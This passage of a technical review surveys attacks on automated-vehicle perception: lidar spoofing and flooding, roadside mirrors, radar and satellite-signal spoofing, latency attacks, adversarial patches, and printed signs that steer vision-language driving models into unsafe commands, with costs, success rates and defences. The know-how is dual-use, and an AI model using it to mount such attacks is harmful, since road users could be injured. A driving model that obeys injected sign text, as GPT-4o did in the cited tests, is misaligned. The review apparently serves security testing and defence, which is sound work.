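Until 2025, the fastest published test on a moving lidar had reached 5 km/h, with the attacker at most 10 metres away. The laser beam must stay on a sensor a few centimetres wide, and at 100 metres a one-degree aiming error puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025) describes a roadside system that tracks a lidar by the light it emits and could aim at a car from 110 metres away.

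They also developed a second flooding attack for lidars with fingerprinting. It concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the target, which makes them much more likely to match the fingerprint by chance. In a stationary outdoor test, it hid a real car 12 metres from a Hesai XT32 with a success rate of 98%.

In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, past a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, and the table gives the results at the highest speed. It also includes two tests in which Autoware controlled a small research vehicle.

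| Attack | Lidar | Distance from the lidar to the target | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian by flooding | Livox Horizon | 20–70 m | 60 km/h | 96–100% success |
| Same attack | Livox Horizon | Under 20 m | 60 km/h | 85% success |
| Hide a pedestrian despite fingerprinting | Hesai AT128 | 40–70 m | 60 km/h | 100% success |
| Same attack | Hesai AT128 | 20–40 m | 60 km/h | 50–87% success |
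| Add a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | 20–30 m | 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points; no detection rate |
| Hide an inflatable car from Autoware | Velodyne VLP-32c | Approach from about 40 m | 5 km/h | Vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Add a wall in front of Autoware | Velodyne VLP-32c | Approach from about 40 m | 15 km/h | Vehicle stopped until the attack ended |

The first result is the most worrying because the car might be unable to stop by the time it reliably detected the pedestrian again. A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, and a half-second delay before braking adds another 8. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective.

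The 50% success rate against the AT128 at 20 to 30 metres is weak evidence that the attack worked, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range without an attack. The attack had a clear effect at 50 to 70 metres, where the detector normally found the pedestrian every time. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at short range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to register the lidar's pulses and so did not fire.

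No single test combined high speed, a newer lidar and driving software in control. The Autoware tests used an early lidar and an older version of the software that grouped points into clusters without a neural network, and the researchers reported demonstrations, not success rates. The site was too small for faster runs, the road was straight and flat, and the researchers knew the height of the lidar. They see no major technical obstacle to attacking a real automated vehicle on a public road, but acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures.

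### Defences against laser attacks

The simplest defence is to buy a lidar with strong random timing and fingerprinting. Manufacturers can make the fingerprint harder to match by tolerating less timing error. Longer codes also make it harder to match, but they need more pulses. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so a lidar that uses more of it on codes would have a shorter range.

Flooding leaves an unusual, random cloud of points, which software should be able to recognise. The car could then slow down, as a driver would in thick fog. An attacker who only wanted to stop traffic would still succeed, as with the safety watchdog discussed earlier.

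Other defences examine the raw light signal before the lidar converts it into points. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal to detect spoofing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to rebuild the scene during an attack, which requires the raw signal because flooding leaves almost nothing useful in the finished point cloud. Most commercial lidars do not give the car access to the raw signal, so a manufacturer would have to arrange access with its supplier.

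Checks on laser light may also miss attacks that don't use a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs a lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even though manufacturers test lidars for electromagnetic compatibility.

### The ATLAS benchmark

Tests with real lasers are slow and involve few detectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that simulates lidar attacks on recorded drives. It is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name.

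ATLAS uses 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of robotaxi recordings. The researchers made twelve altered versions, with more than 460,000 point clouds in total. In each version, 3.2 seconds of normal data alternate with 3.2 seconds of attacked data.

Six versions add a false car of 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points, which either stays at a fixed place on the road or keeps a constant distance from the vehicle. The other six remove points from a sector between 10 and 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. Adding a car counts as a success if the detector draws a box closely matching the false car, and removing points counts as a success if no box closely matches the real vehicle.

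The team tested nine detectors, and the table below shows seven of them. The accuracy column gives each detector's average precision on unaltered data, from 0 to 100. The false car is the densest version, at a fixed location.

| Detector | Scans used | Accuracy | False car detected | Real vehicle missed, 20° sector | Real vehicle missed, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
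| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, four scans | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF, eight scans | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Detectors that do well on ordinary data tend to cope better with missing points but are more easily deceived by added ones. Replacing CenterPoint, Autoware's default detector, with PTT would improve accuracy and resistance to the widest removal attack, but the vehicle would detect more false cars. The attack is less effective in the wider sector because the simulation removes only 90% of the points there, compared with 100% in the 20-degree sector. This fits the driving tests, in which the attacker had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the person reliably.

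A longer memory helped less than one might expect. When the attack stopped, PTT's failure rate in one removal setting fell from about 85% to 10% at the first clean scan, although the other 31 scans it used still came from the attack. The detectors evidently rely mostly on the latest scan, which speeds up recovery but also allows a single false scan to seriously disrupt detection.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the weakness to false cars comes from a common training method, in which engineers paste recorded objects into other scenes to give the network more examples. This may teach the network to accept objects that do not fit their surroundings. The evidence is indirect. When the researchers added an early memory stage to PHiM, it helped against removal but mostly made injection worse. Training the same detector with and without pasted objects would test the explanation more directly.

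### Which parts of ATLAS reflect real equipment

The removal attack is better supported by measurements. Its removal rates come from the NDSS 2025 measurements on a stationary Hesai AT128, and the chance that the attack fires at a given distance comes from the driving tests. The benchmark counts a removal attempt only if the simulated attack fires, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean a roadside attacker would hide the vehicle in every scan.

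The false cars are recordings of real cars from the Waymo data, which the software inserts into new scenes. It also removes any false points that a nearer object would block. The number of points is well within what researchers have injected with lasers, but the benchmark assumes that an attacker can place them in an exact shape. Among the lidars in the NDSS 2024 study, only the VLP-16 allowed this. The injection results are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed on a car with a newer lidar. The benchmark's developers want to check their rankings with real spoofing equipment.

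### Making the car lose its place

An attacker can shift a car's estimated position without creating an obstacle by disrupting how the car matches its lidar points to its map or to earlier scans. An error of 0.29 metres may be enough to take a car over the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 metres on a motorway.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) first looked for places where the attack would work. On a street with buildings on all sides, the car can still find its position if an attacker disturbs the lidar points from one direction. In an open area with a single building, most of the useful points may lie within the attacker's reach. Their score measures how strongly the useful points cluster in one direction, and operators can use it to find weak places on their own routes.

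They tested the attack outdoors on a small ground vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar, from up to 50 metres away. Flooding shifted the estimated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on the positioning software, and a false wall shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The vehicle used lidar alone, and the team had limited its range to 50 metres. These figures are errors in the estimated position and do not show how far a vehicle would have left its lane.

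*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up attack that also works where there are plenty of landmarks. The attack injects a fake flat or corner-shaped wall that moves towards and away from the car, so that the software repeatedly matches points to the wrong surface. In simulation, it caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. Two of the three positioning programs combined lidar with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, but this did not protect them.

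The attack's success rate was close to 100% in a real experiment, but only indoors and with a VLP-16 lidar. The 100 trials for each program were repeated runs of the software on recorded data, not separate laser attacks. The attack also requires predicting the lidar's timing, so newer sensors should make it much harder.

The same paper proposes a defence that uses sensors most automated vehicles already have. The car estimates its movement separately from inertial sensors, and compares this with the lidar result:

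D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂

E₁ is the disagreement about direction, E₂ is the disagreement about speed, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the car uses the inertial estimate instead of the lidar position until the attack ends, then restarts the lidar software. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the errors.

The inertial estimate also drifts, so it is only useful during a short attack. The check detects sudden changes, so it would probably be less effective against an attacker who moved the position slowly. The researchers tuned the weights in simulation and found it hard to choose them for an unknown route.

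An attacker can also disturb localisation without a laser. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, covered landmarks with material that absorbs infrared light, so the lidar received no points from them. Hiding a few important areas made Autoware's position estimate drift noticeably. To choose what to cover, the attacker must know the route and have a copy of the localisation model.

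### Mirrors by the roadside

A mirror can make a lidar misplace or miss objects using only the lidar's own pulses. If a pulse reflects off the mirror onto another object and returns by the same path, the lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. It therefore places the object behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the lidar-to-mirror and mirror-to-object distances added together. If the mirror sends the pulse away instead, the lidar doesn't detect whatever is behind the mirror.

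*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested a mirror attack, using about $60 worth of mirrors, on a Kia Soul with an Ouster OS1-128 lidar and Autoware. CenterPoint detected a nonexistent car with 65% confidence when four mirror tiles were used and 74% when six were used. When Autoware drove towards the six tiles at 8 km/h, it stopped for the false obstacle. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, it stopped before a turn or braked abruptly in the middle of it.

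In a separate test, a mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres from the car at every angle the team tried. The car was stationary, so this doesn't show that the cone would stay hidden as the car approached.

Random timing and fingerprinting cannot stop these attacks, because the returning pulses are genuine. The OS1-128 belongs to the same family as the OS1-32, into which a laser attacker could inject only 28 points. The researchers suggest adding a thermal camera, which would detect no separate heat source where the lidar reported a car. It could also reveal the mirror, since the glass was cooler than the road. This works less well in hot weather or when the mirror is small and far away.

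### Radar

Most car radars send a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference Δf gives the distance:

R = cΔf / (2S)

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises. The radar calculates speed from small changes between successive echoes. An attacker who transmits a similar wave can create an object with a false distance and speed, while strong noise can hide real objects.

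In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu jammed the radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, and the vehicle ahead disappeared from the Tesla's display. They needed expensive laboratory equipment and did not test the car in traffic.

Later attacks have required less information about the radar. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues at Duke University, 2024) estimates an unknown radar's signal in real time, then adds, hides or moves objects in the radar's output. The team demonstrated it on a physical prototype, but measured its effect on the radar's detections, not on the braking of a production car.

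A radar attack developed at the University at Buffalo works without transmitting a signal. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) changed a vehicle's radar echo by attaching small objects made from 3D-printed shapes and metal foil. Two of these objects, disguised as car signs, could mislead the neural network that interprets the radar data. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu's team used two small objects to hide a vehicle from a research car's camera, lidar and radar together.

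The Buffalo attack requires access to the vehicle being hidden from the radar. This is easy if the attacker owns the vehicle and parks it in the road, but much harder if it belongs to someone else. The attack also exploits a neural network, so success against one radar system is weak evidence that it would work against a production radar that processes echoes differently.

Changing a radar's waveform unpredictably makes its signal harder to imitate, just as random timing does for a lidar. This does not help against the foil-covered objects, because they reflect the radar's own signal. To defend against them, a manufacturer would have to train the network on altered echoes or compare the radar's readings with those of other sensors.

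### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a travel time changes the measured distance by 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of civilian signals is public, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false signals that the receiver accepts.

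In 2019, Regulus Cyber, an Israeli security company, spoofed the positioning signals of a Tesla Model 3 that was following a route on a motorway at about 95 km/h with its automated navigation switched on. The false signals made the car behave as if its exit were close, so it slowed sharply, signalled and turned off the main road too early. This is a stronger result than any of the radar tests, because a production car changed course at motorway speed. But the company sells protection against spoofing, and its antenna was on the roof of the test car. An attacker in another vehicle would have to transmit from farther away and keep up with the target.

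Robotaxis usually combine satellite positioning with lidar and inertial sensors, which can correct a false position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that such a system can still give too much weight to the satellite signal when its other estimates are uncertain. They timed their attack to these moments, then quickly increased the error. The attack could push the car off the road in at least 97% of cases, but they tested it on recorded sensor data and in simulation, not on a moving car.

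False positioning signals could weaken one proposed protection for the motorway pilot, which is to compare speed-limit signs with a map in case a sign has been altered. If the signals place the car on a parallel road, it may look up the wrong limit.

Receivers can check the direction and strength of the signals, since genuine ones come from different parts of the sky. Europe's Galileo system has offered free authentication of its navigation messages since July 2025. This lets receivers reject forged messages, but an attacker may still record genuine signals and replay them with a delay, so it remains useful to compare the results with wheel speed and inertial sensors.

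### What each attack requires

Attackers need very different resources for these attacks, and the most impressive laboratory result isn't necessarily the easiest to repeat on a road.

| Attack | Equipment | Access | Skill and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser: add an object of chosen shape | Custom laser system with precise timing | Clear view of the lidar | Experts in optics and electronics; predictable lidar timing |
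| Laser: hide an object by flooding | Custom laser and aiming system | Clear view throughout the approach | Experts to build it; little knowledge of the lidar |
| Laser: hide an object despite fingerprinting | As above, with a receiver for the lidar's pulses | Clear view throughout the approach | Experts; rough knowledge of the scan |
| Laser: shift the car's position | Laser and aiming system | A suitable place on a known route | Experts; a survey of the route |
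| Mirrors | About $60 of ordinary mirrors | A place beside the road | Some trial and error; no knowledge of the software |
| Infrared-absorbing covers | Special material | Landmarks along the route | Experts; a copy of the localisation model |
| Radar: false signals | Programmable radio equipment | Clear view of the radar | Radar experts |
| Radar: shaped objects | 3D printer and metal foil | The vehicle to be hidden | Experts to design them; almost none to attach them |
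| Satellite positioning | Small radio transmitter | Close to the target, usually for some time | Moderate; more to deceive a system with several sensors |

The tape attack from the previous section needs even less equipment than the mirrors, but the attacker has to touch the car.

The laser system used in the 60 km/h tests cost about $2,300 in parts, plus roughly $11,400 for laboratory equipment and a laptop. The researchers expect that cheaper electronics could replace the most expensive instrument. Building and aiming the system is therefore a bigger obstacle than its cost, and a ready-made device would remove much of that difficulty.

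The easiest attack route matters most for the motorway pilot's TARA, which gave the false lidar obstacle a low feasibility rating because it assumed the attacker would use a laser. Mirrors would need less skill and no special equipment, and could raise the rating to high if they worked at motorway speed, which nobody has yet shown. In some of the mirror trials, a person drove the car towards the mirrors from about 20 metres away. At 130 km/h, the pilot would cover that distance in roughly half a second, so a lidar with ten scans a second would have only five or six chances to detect the false obstacle. A tester could start by measuring how many scans the pilot needs before it brakes.

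## When a perception error changes how the vehicle drives

For many of the attacks in the last two sections, researchers showed a missed sign, a false obstacle or a shifted position but did not measure what the car would do next. An error changes how the car drives only if it gets through tracking, sensor fusion, prediction and planning in time to matter. These stages remove many errors, but they can also make a small one dangerous.

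### Hidden stop signs that the car still obeyed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car drive through a junction. They printed signs altered by RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks that researchers later tried on production cars, and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often four public detectors found the signs in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers, and deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

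The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% on its detector, and the average was about 45%. Yet the car never crossed the stop line, whether it was travelling at 40, 48 or 56 km/h.

The 71.2% miss rate overstates the attack's effect. It is an unweighted average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector missed the sign even without an attack. The unaltered sign's average miss rate is 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. One SIB attack had its main effect between 20 and 25 metres, where it cut the detection rate from about 80% to 38%. But the car needs only about 15 metres to brake from 48 km/h, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time.

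The simulation may understate the effect of the attacks because it deleted detections at random, frame by frame, so some detections soon got through even at a deletion rate of 60%. In the tests on production cars, a pattern worked either on every approach or on none, which suggests that real misses come in long runs.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already found similar results in simulation in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*. The RP2 and SIB attacks caused no stop-sign violations, and a third attack worked at 16 km/h but not at 24 to 48 km/h. But when Wang's team redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the size of the sign at each range, violations rose from none to around 70% of runs. So the earlier failures don't show that tracking makes a car safe from such attacks.

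### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew a system error propagation graph for each attack, which can be used to find such obstacles before running a test. Each graph is written G = (V, T), where V is a set of nodes and T is a set of transitions between them. A node is a physical attack, an error in part of the driving system, or a consequence such as a collision. Each transition has a condition and can join several nodes, for example when a camera error and a lidar error combine in sensor fusion.

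Each node has attributes, and three of them decide most cases:

- **Precision:** how closely the attacker can control the error.
- **Continuity:** whether the error lasts for one frame, comes and goes over several, or appears in every frame.
- **Distance:** whether the error appears close enough to the car to need an immediate response, near enough to matter soon, or too far away to matter.

The graph also records the size of the error, whether the target vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time. Written rules keep the graphs consistent. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity, and an error must be close before it can lead to braking or a collision.

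Fifteen researchers each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. A tester can use a graph to list what an attack needs, but not to calculate how likely the attack is to succeed. AI models from 2025 drew 65–70% of the graphs without errors, so a tester could probably use a current model to draft one.

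### A false vehicle too far away to cause braking

In the review's worked example, an attacker uses a laser to make a lidar report a vehicle that does not exist. On the direct route, the detector reports the vehicle, sensor fusion retains it, and the planner commands braking. This works only if the false vehicle is close. Zhang and colleagues think it is difficult to place one within 5 metres of a modern lidar, because the attacker would have to imitate the dense cloud of points that a real vehicle produces at that distance.

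A perception error can also affect driving through prediction. Suppose the false vehicle appears 40 metres ahead in the next lane and moves sideways towards the car's own lane at one metre per second. The tracker gives it an identity and a speed, and the prediction module extends its path. The path enters the car's lane three seconds into the future, so the planner brakes for the predicted collision, even though the attacker did not need to place any points near the car.

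Zhang and colleagues believe that existing equipment can produce such a moving object. There is reason to doubt this, because in the previous section's measurements an attacker could draw a chosen shape on only one of seven lidars, an old model. An attack through prediction does not need a close object, but it does need a steady, well-controlled one.

What counts as close also depends on speed. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs about 94 metres from 130 km/h at the same deceleration. The motorway pilot might therefore brake hard for a stationary false obstacle 90 metres away, without any input from the prediction module.

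### The review's findings

Zhang and colleagues draw eight findings from their graphs:

- Fusion makes it much harder to attack a car through one sensor, but few researchers test their attacks against it.
- Weather, lighting and gaps in the attacker's knowledge make errors less precise.
- Some attacks work only if the error continues over consecutive frames.
- An error usually has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking or a collision.
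- A chain of AI models lacks many features of a real driving system, so tests on it can mislead.
- Misread signs, delays and wrong predictions cause harm only in certain traffic situations.
- Tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error, provided that it is precise and lasts long enough.
- An error in the car's own position can spread to detection, prediction and planning, because all three rely on it.

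A tracker's memory makes real objects harder to hide and false ones easier to sustain, as sign memory does in some production cars. If a detector processes ten frames a second and an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of them, the pedestrian stays hidden for a whole second only 35% of the time, assuming misses are independent.

Planning software contains safeguards that research prototypes often leave out. Apollo smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement. It uses its neural network for prediction only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for a slow object. In one published attack, researchers placed objects around a parked car to make the prediction module forecast that the car would move, but Apollo would not have made a prediction for a parked car.

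Planning can amplify errors too. In another study the review covers, harmless objects in carefully chosen places made planners brake or take a detour. An attacker with a laser might get the same result by creating a false object beside the road, which would be easier than creating one directly ahead.

### Overlooked routes to a wrong decision

The researchers also used the graphs to identify twelve attack routes that earlier work had largely overlooked. They tested three on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, using published models for detection, tracking and prediction.

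| Route | Error that the researchers introduced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class to lost track | The label of a nearby car changed to "motorcycle" for half a second | The tracker dropped the car and its history, and the new track was too short for a prediction |
| Delay in one sensor | Lidar data arrived one second after the camera data | The fused detector misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
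| Wrong position to wrong prediction | The car's own position was off by less than a metre | The predicted path of another vehicle turned towards the car |

Misclassification is probably the most useful perception error for a tester to find. Autoware and Apollo both use an object's class when they match detections to tracks, so labelling a car as a motorcycle could make the vehicle lose its record of how that car was moving. A robustness test might count the same error as minor because the detector still found an object in the right place.

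In these demonstrations, the researchers altered the data in software and tested the effect only on perception or prediction, not on a planner or vehicle. They did not test the other nine routes, which include attacking two sensors together and using several attacks in sequence to keep a car stuck at a junction.

### When a second sensor helps

If a laser removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the person. In the graph, an error passes through sensor fusion only if it dominates the combined result. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had evaluated only four on a system with fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore weak evidence about cars with several kinds of sensor.

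How well multiple sensors protect a car depends on how it combines them and what the attacker wants. Suppose a car brakes only when camera and lidar both report an obstacle. An attacker who wants it to brake for nothing must deceive both, but one who wants to hide a real obstacle needs to deceive only one. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the reverse is true. A tester should try both kinds of attack, because a rule that protects against one can make the other easier.

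Fusion inside a neural network has no such explicit rule. In the ATLAS benchmark, the LoGoNet detector used unaltered camera images as well as attacked lidar data, but it missed hidden vehicles about as often as similar lidar-only detectors.

Attackers can also target sensor fusion. Researchers have made objects that neither camera nor lidar detects, and have placed false lidar points where they outweigh the camera's evidence. Comparing readings with nearby vehicles by radio could help, though Tsai and colleagues point out that this works only when another vehicle is within range.

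### Correct answers that arrive too late

A delay attack can cause a crash even if every detection is correct. Gu, Gao and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) that many such attacks overload a step in the perception pipeline. A camera detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them and removes duplicates. Comparison time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes could take about 100 times as long. The final object list may look normal, and a monitor that checks only accuracy would raise no alarm.

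Slowing one step does not slow the whole pipeline by the same factor. If the steps run one after another, the new processing time is

T′ = T[1 + s(k − 1)]

where T is the normal time, s is the attacked step's share of it, and k is how many times longer that step takes. Making a step ten times slower increases the total by only 45% if the step normally takes 5% of the time, but makes the total 5.5 times as long if it takes half.

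In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the whole camera pipeline. They argue that earlier attacks slowed only detection and so had little chance of causing a crash. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a projector to cause delays in the physical world, averaging 2.5 seconds across several systems and scenes. A car travels about 35 metres in that time at 50 km/h, and 90 metres at 130 km/h. Projected light is easiest to see in the dark, which limits when an attacker could use it.

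Whether a delay causes harm also depends on how much spare time the system has, whether late frames pile up, and what the car does when data are late. If the planner keeps using the last object list, it may miss someone who has just stepped into the road. If a watchdog stops the car, the attacker has caused an emergency stop. The error-injection tests showed that a delay of little more than half a second can be enough to cause harm.

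Gu and colleagues recommend limiting the work that enters a computationally heavy step. Limiting the number of objects that leave the step is too late, because the computer has already done the work. A tester should check what the limit discards, since an attacker might fill the list with false boxes that score higher than a real pedestrian.

### Driving systems built as one model

Zhang's review leaves out end-to-end driving models. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. They left the other sensors working and altered only the camera images, imitating blur from sound waves, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint ghost objects.

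The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

| Camera attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
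| Ghost objects (stronger version) | Every frame | 5 | 50 |
| Ghost objects (stronger version) | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Severe interference | Every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe interference | Every 4th | 100 | 13 |
| Severe interference | Every 11th | 22 | 100 |

Constant blur was disastrous for both models, but the other results are irregular. They all come from one 1,130-metre route, and a single collision can lower a perfect score to 60, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Interfuser's safety controller limits its commands, which probably helped it under attack. The controller also made it so cautious that it ran out of time in the normal run, yet it finished three of the attacked runs without an offence. Testers should therefore report collisions separately from progress along the route.

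The researchers also built a detector that compares images from three cameras and two moments in time. It needs no access to the driving model, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But they trained it on the same three attacks, in the same simulator, and assumed that the attacker did not know about it, so the result does not show that it would recognise a new attack.

### Patterns and words that mislead vision-language models

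In a car, a vision-language model can describe the scene and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested misleading patterns placed on a simulated bus shelter and a motorway billboard. With the attack, three driving models recommended accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it.

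These are shares of unsafe recommendations, not of crashes. The researchers report that failures lasted six to eight frames in a row, or more than three seconds, so waiting for several frames to agree before acting would not help. The duration is uncertain because the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per trial, but at 85 km/h the car would pass the billboard about 3.4 seconds after it came into view, which leaves time for only seven frames half a second apart.

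One of the models, LeapVAD, still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but gave the unsafe recommendation in 68.4%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. The mention count relied on keywords such as "crossing", so the 48.2% figure may be somewhat too high.

An attacker can also use signs with misleading written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added such signs to road images and gave the images to DriveLM, a driving system that questions a vision-language model about the scene. On images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 51.3% with InternVL, a smaller open model. Without a sign, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 2.1% and 33.1% of cases, so the signs raised the rate by 79.8 percentage points for GPT-4o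 but only 18.2 for InternVL.

The team then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle that had an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 88% to 93% of cases with a sign, compared with 4% without one. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still followed the sign. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which many passers-by might not understand, also worked on DriveLM.

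Both models are now old, and neither was trained specifically for driving. How newer models would do is hard to predict. *SCAM* (2025), a test with handwritten words on everyday objects, found that models with larger language components were less easily misled. Burbano and colleagues found the opposite pattern between their two models, and suggest that GPT-4o was easier to misdirect because it reads text better. A manufacturer would have to test its own model and repeat the test after each update.

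The car cannot ignore text, because it has to obey temporary signs and people directing traffic. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the model should assess whether an instruction suits the situation. A separate check that stops the car from driving into a detected obstacle would be easier to test, provided it does not use the same model.

Text can also cause delays. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for too long. The model's computation grows with the length of its answer, so a time limit on reasoning is a natural defence, as long as the car has a safe action ready when time runs out.

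### Testing without an object list

In a system built as one model, a tester may see only the sensor data going in and the trajectory or commands coming out, and cannot follow a false obstacle from stage to stage. The tester also cannot inject errors into an object list, and many defences that check for implausible objects will not work.

The tester therefore has to judge the driving itself by comparing many pairs of runs, with and without the attack. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) shows how to do part of this. Its platform ran two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, through more than 500 traffic situations based on real drives, with other vehicles cutting in or braking suddenly, and compared the results with those in steady traffic. The study did not attack the sensors, but a security team could add altered signs or delayed images to the same situations.

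A written explanation from a vision-language model is a poor substitute for an object list. LeapVAD and GPT-4o both recognised a danger and still recommended driving towards it, so a tester who checked only the description would have passed them. Without intermediate outputs, testers also find it harder to work out why an attack failed. The pattern may have had no effect on the model, or the car may have been too far away for the effect to matter. In the second case, the attack could succeed at another speed.

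### Simulation and real vehicles

Most evidence on complete driving systems comes from simulation, because researchers can crash a simulated car hundreds of times. The experiments differ in how far they traced the perception error through the system.

| Experiment | Setting | Last effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: hidden stop signs | Filmed signs and a simulated car | The original attacks caused no violations |
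| Zhang and colleagues: overlooked routes | Recorded drives | Missed objects and wrong or missing predictions |
| Sahu and colleagues: camera disturbances | Simulated car | Collisions and traffic offences |
| Fernandez and colleagues: roadside patterns | Simulated car | Unsafe recommendations |
| Burbano and colleagues: misleading text | Printed signs and a small robot | Unsafe commands |
| Lidar attacks on Autoware | Small research vehicle, up to 15 km/h | Collision with an inflatable car; unnecessary stop |
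| False satellite signals | Tesla Model 3 on a motorway | Car left the main road too early |

None of the experiments on end-to-end or vision-language models used a full-size car. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that weaknesses found in simulation also appear in physical systems, but they list closed-course tests as necessary future work.

Simulation of the whole car suggested that the published attacks on stop signs would rarely work, and most of them did fail on production cars. The simulation predicted this better than the attacks' success rates on detectors tested alone did. But it did not predict that two patterns would hide the sign from one car on every approach, and it did not include the long memory for signs that three of the four cars turned out to have.

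A manufacturer can combine the methods more closely than Wang's team did. It could drive its own camera past an altered sign, record which frames the detector misses, and replay that sequence in a simulation of the complete car. This would preserve long runs of misses, which random deletion breaks up. The manufacturer could then use a closed track to test the few cases in which the simulated car failed.

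## Whether updates, training data and cloud services are easier targets than sensors

Suppose 60,000 vehicles a day use a stretch of motorway and one in a hundred has the motorway pilot. About 600 cars with the pilot would pass an altered speed-limit sign there each day until someone noticed it. A tampered model package could reach every car with the pilot in a single update. The package nonetheless has the lower risk value in the earlier TARA. Whether that is right depends on how well manufacturers protect the services, data and software outside the car.

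How many cars a tampered model endangers also depends on what the attacker changed. A model that misses all stationary vehicles endangers every car that installs it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, so the attacker still has to place the trigger on a road, and only passing cars respond to it. The backdoor makes the attack more reliable, because the same trigger should work on every car that runs the model, whereas most of the patterns that researchers tried on production cars never hid a sign.

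### Reported flaws in connected cars

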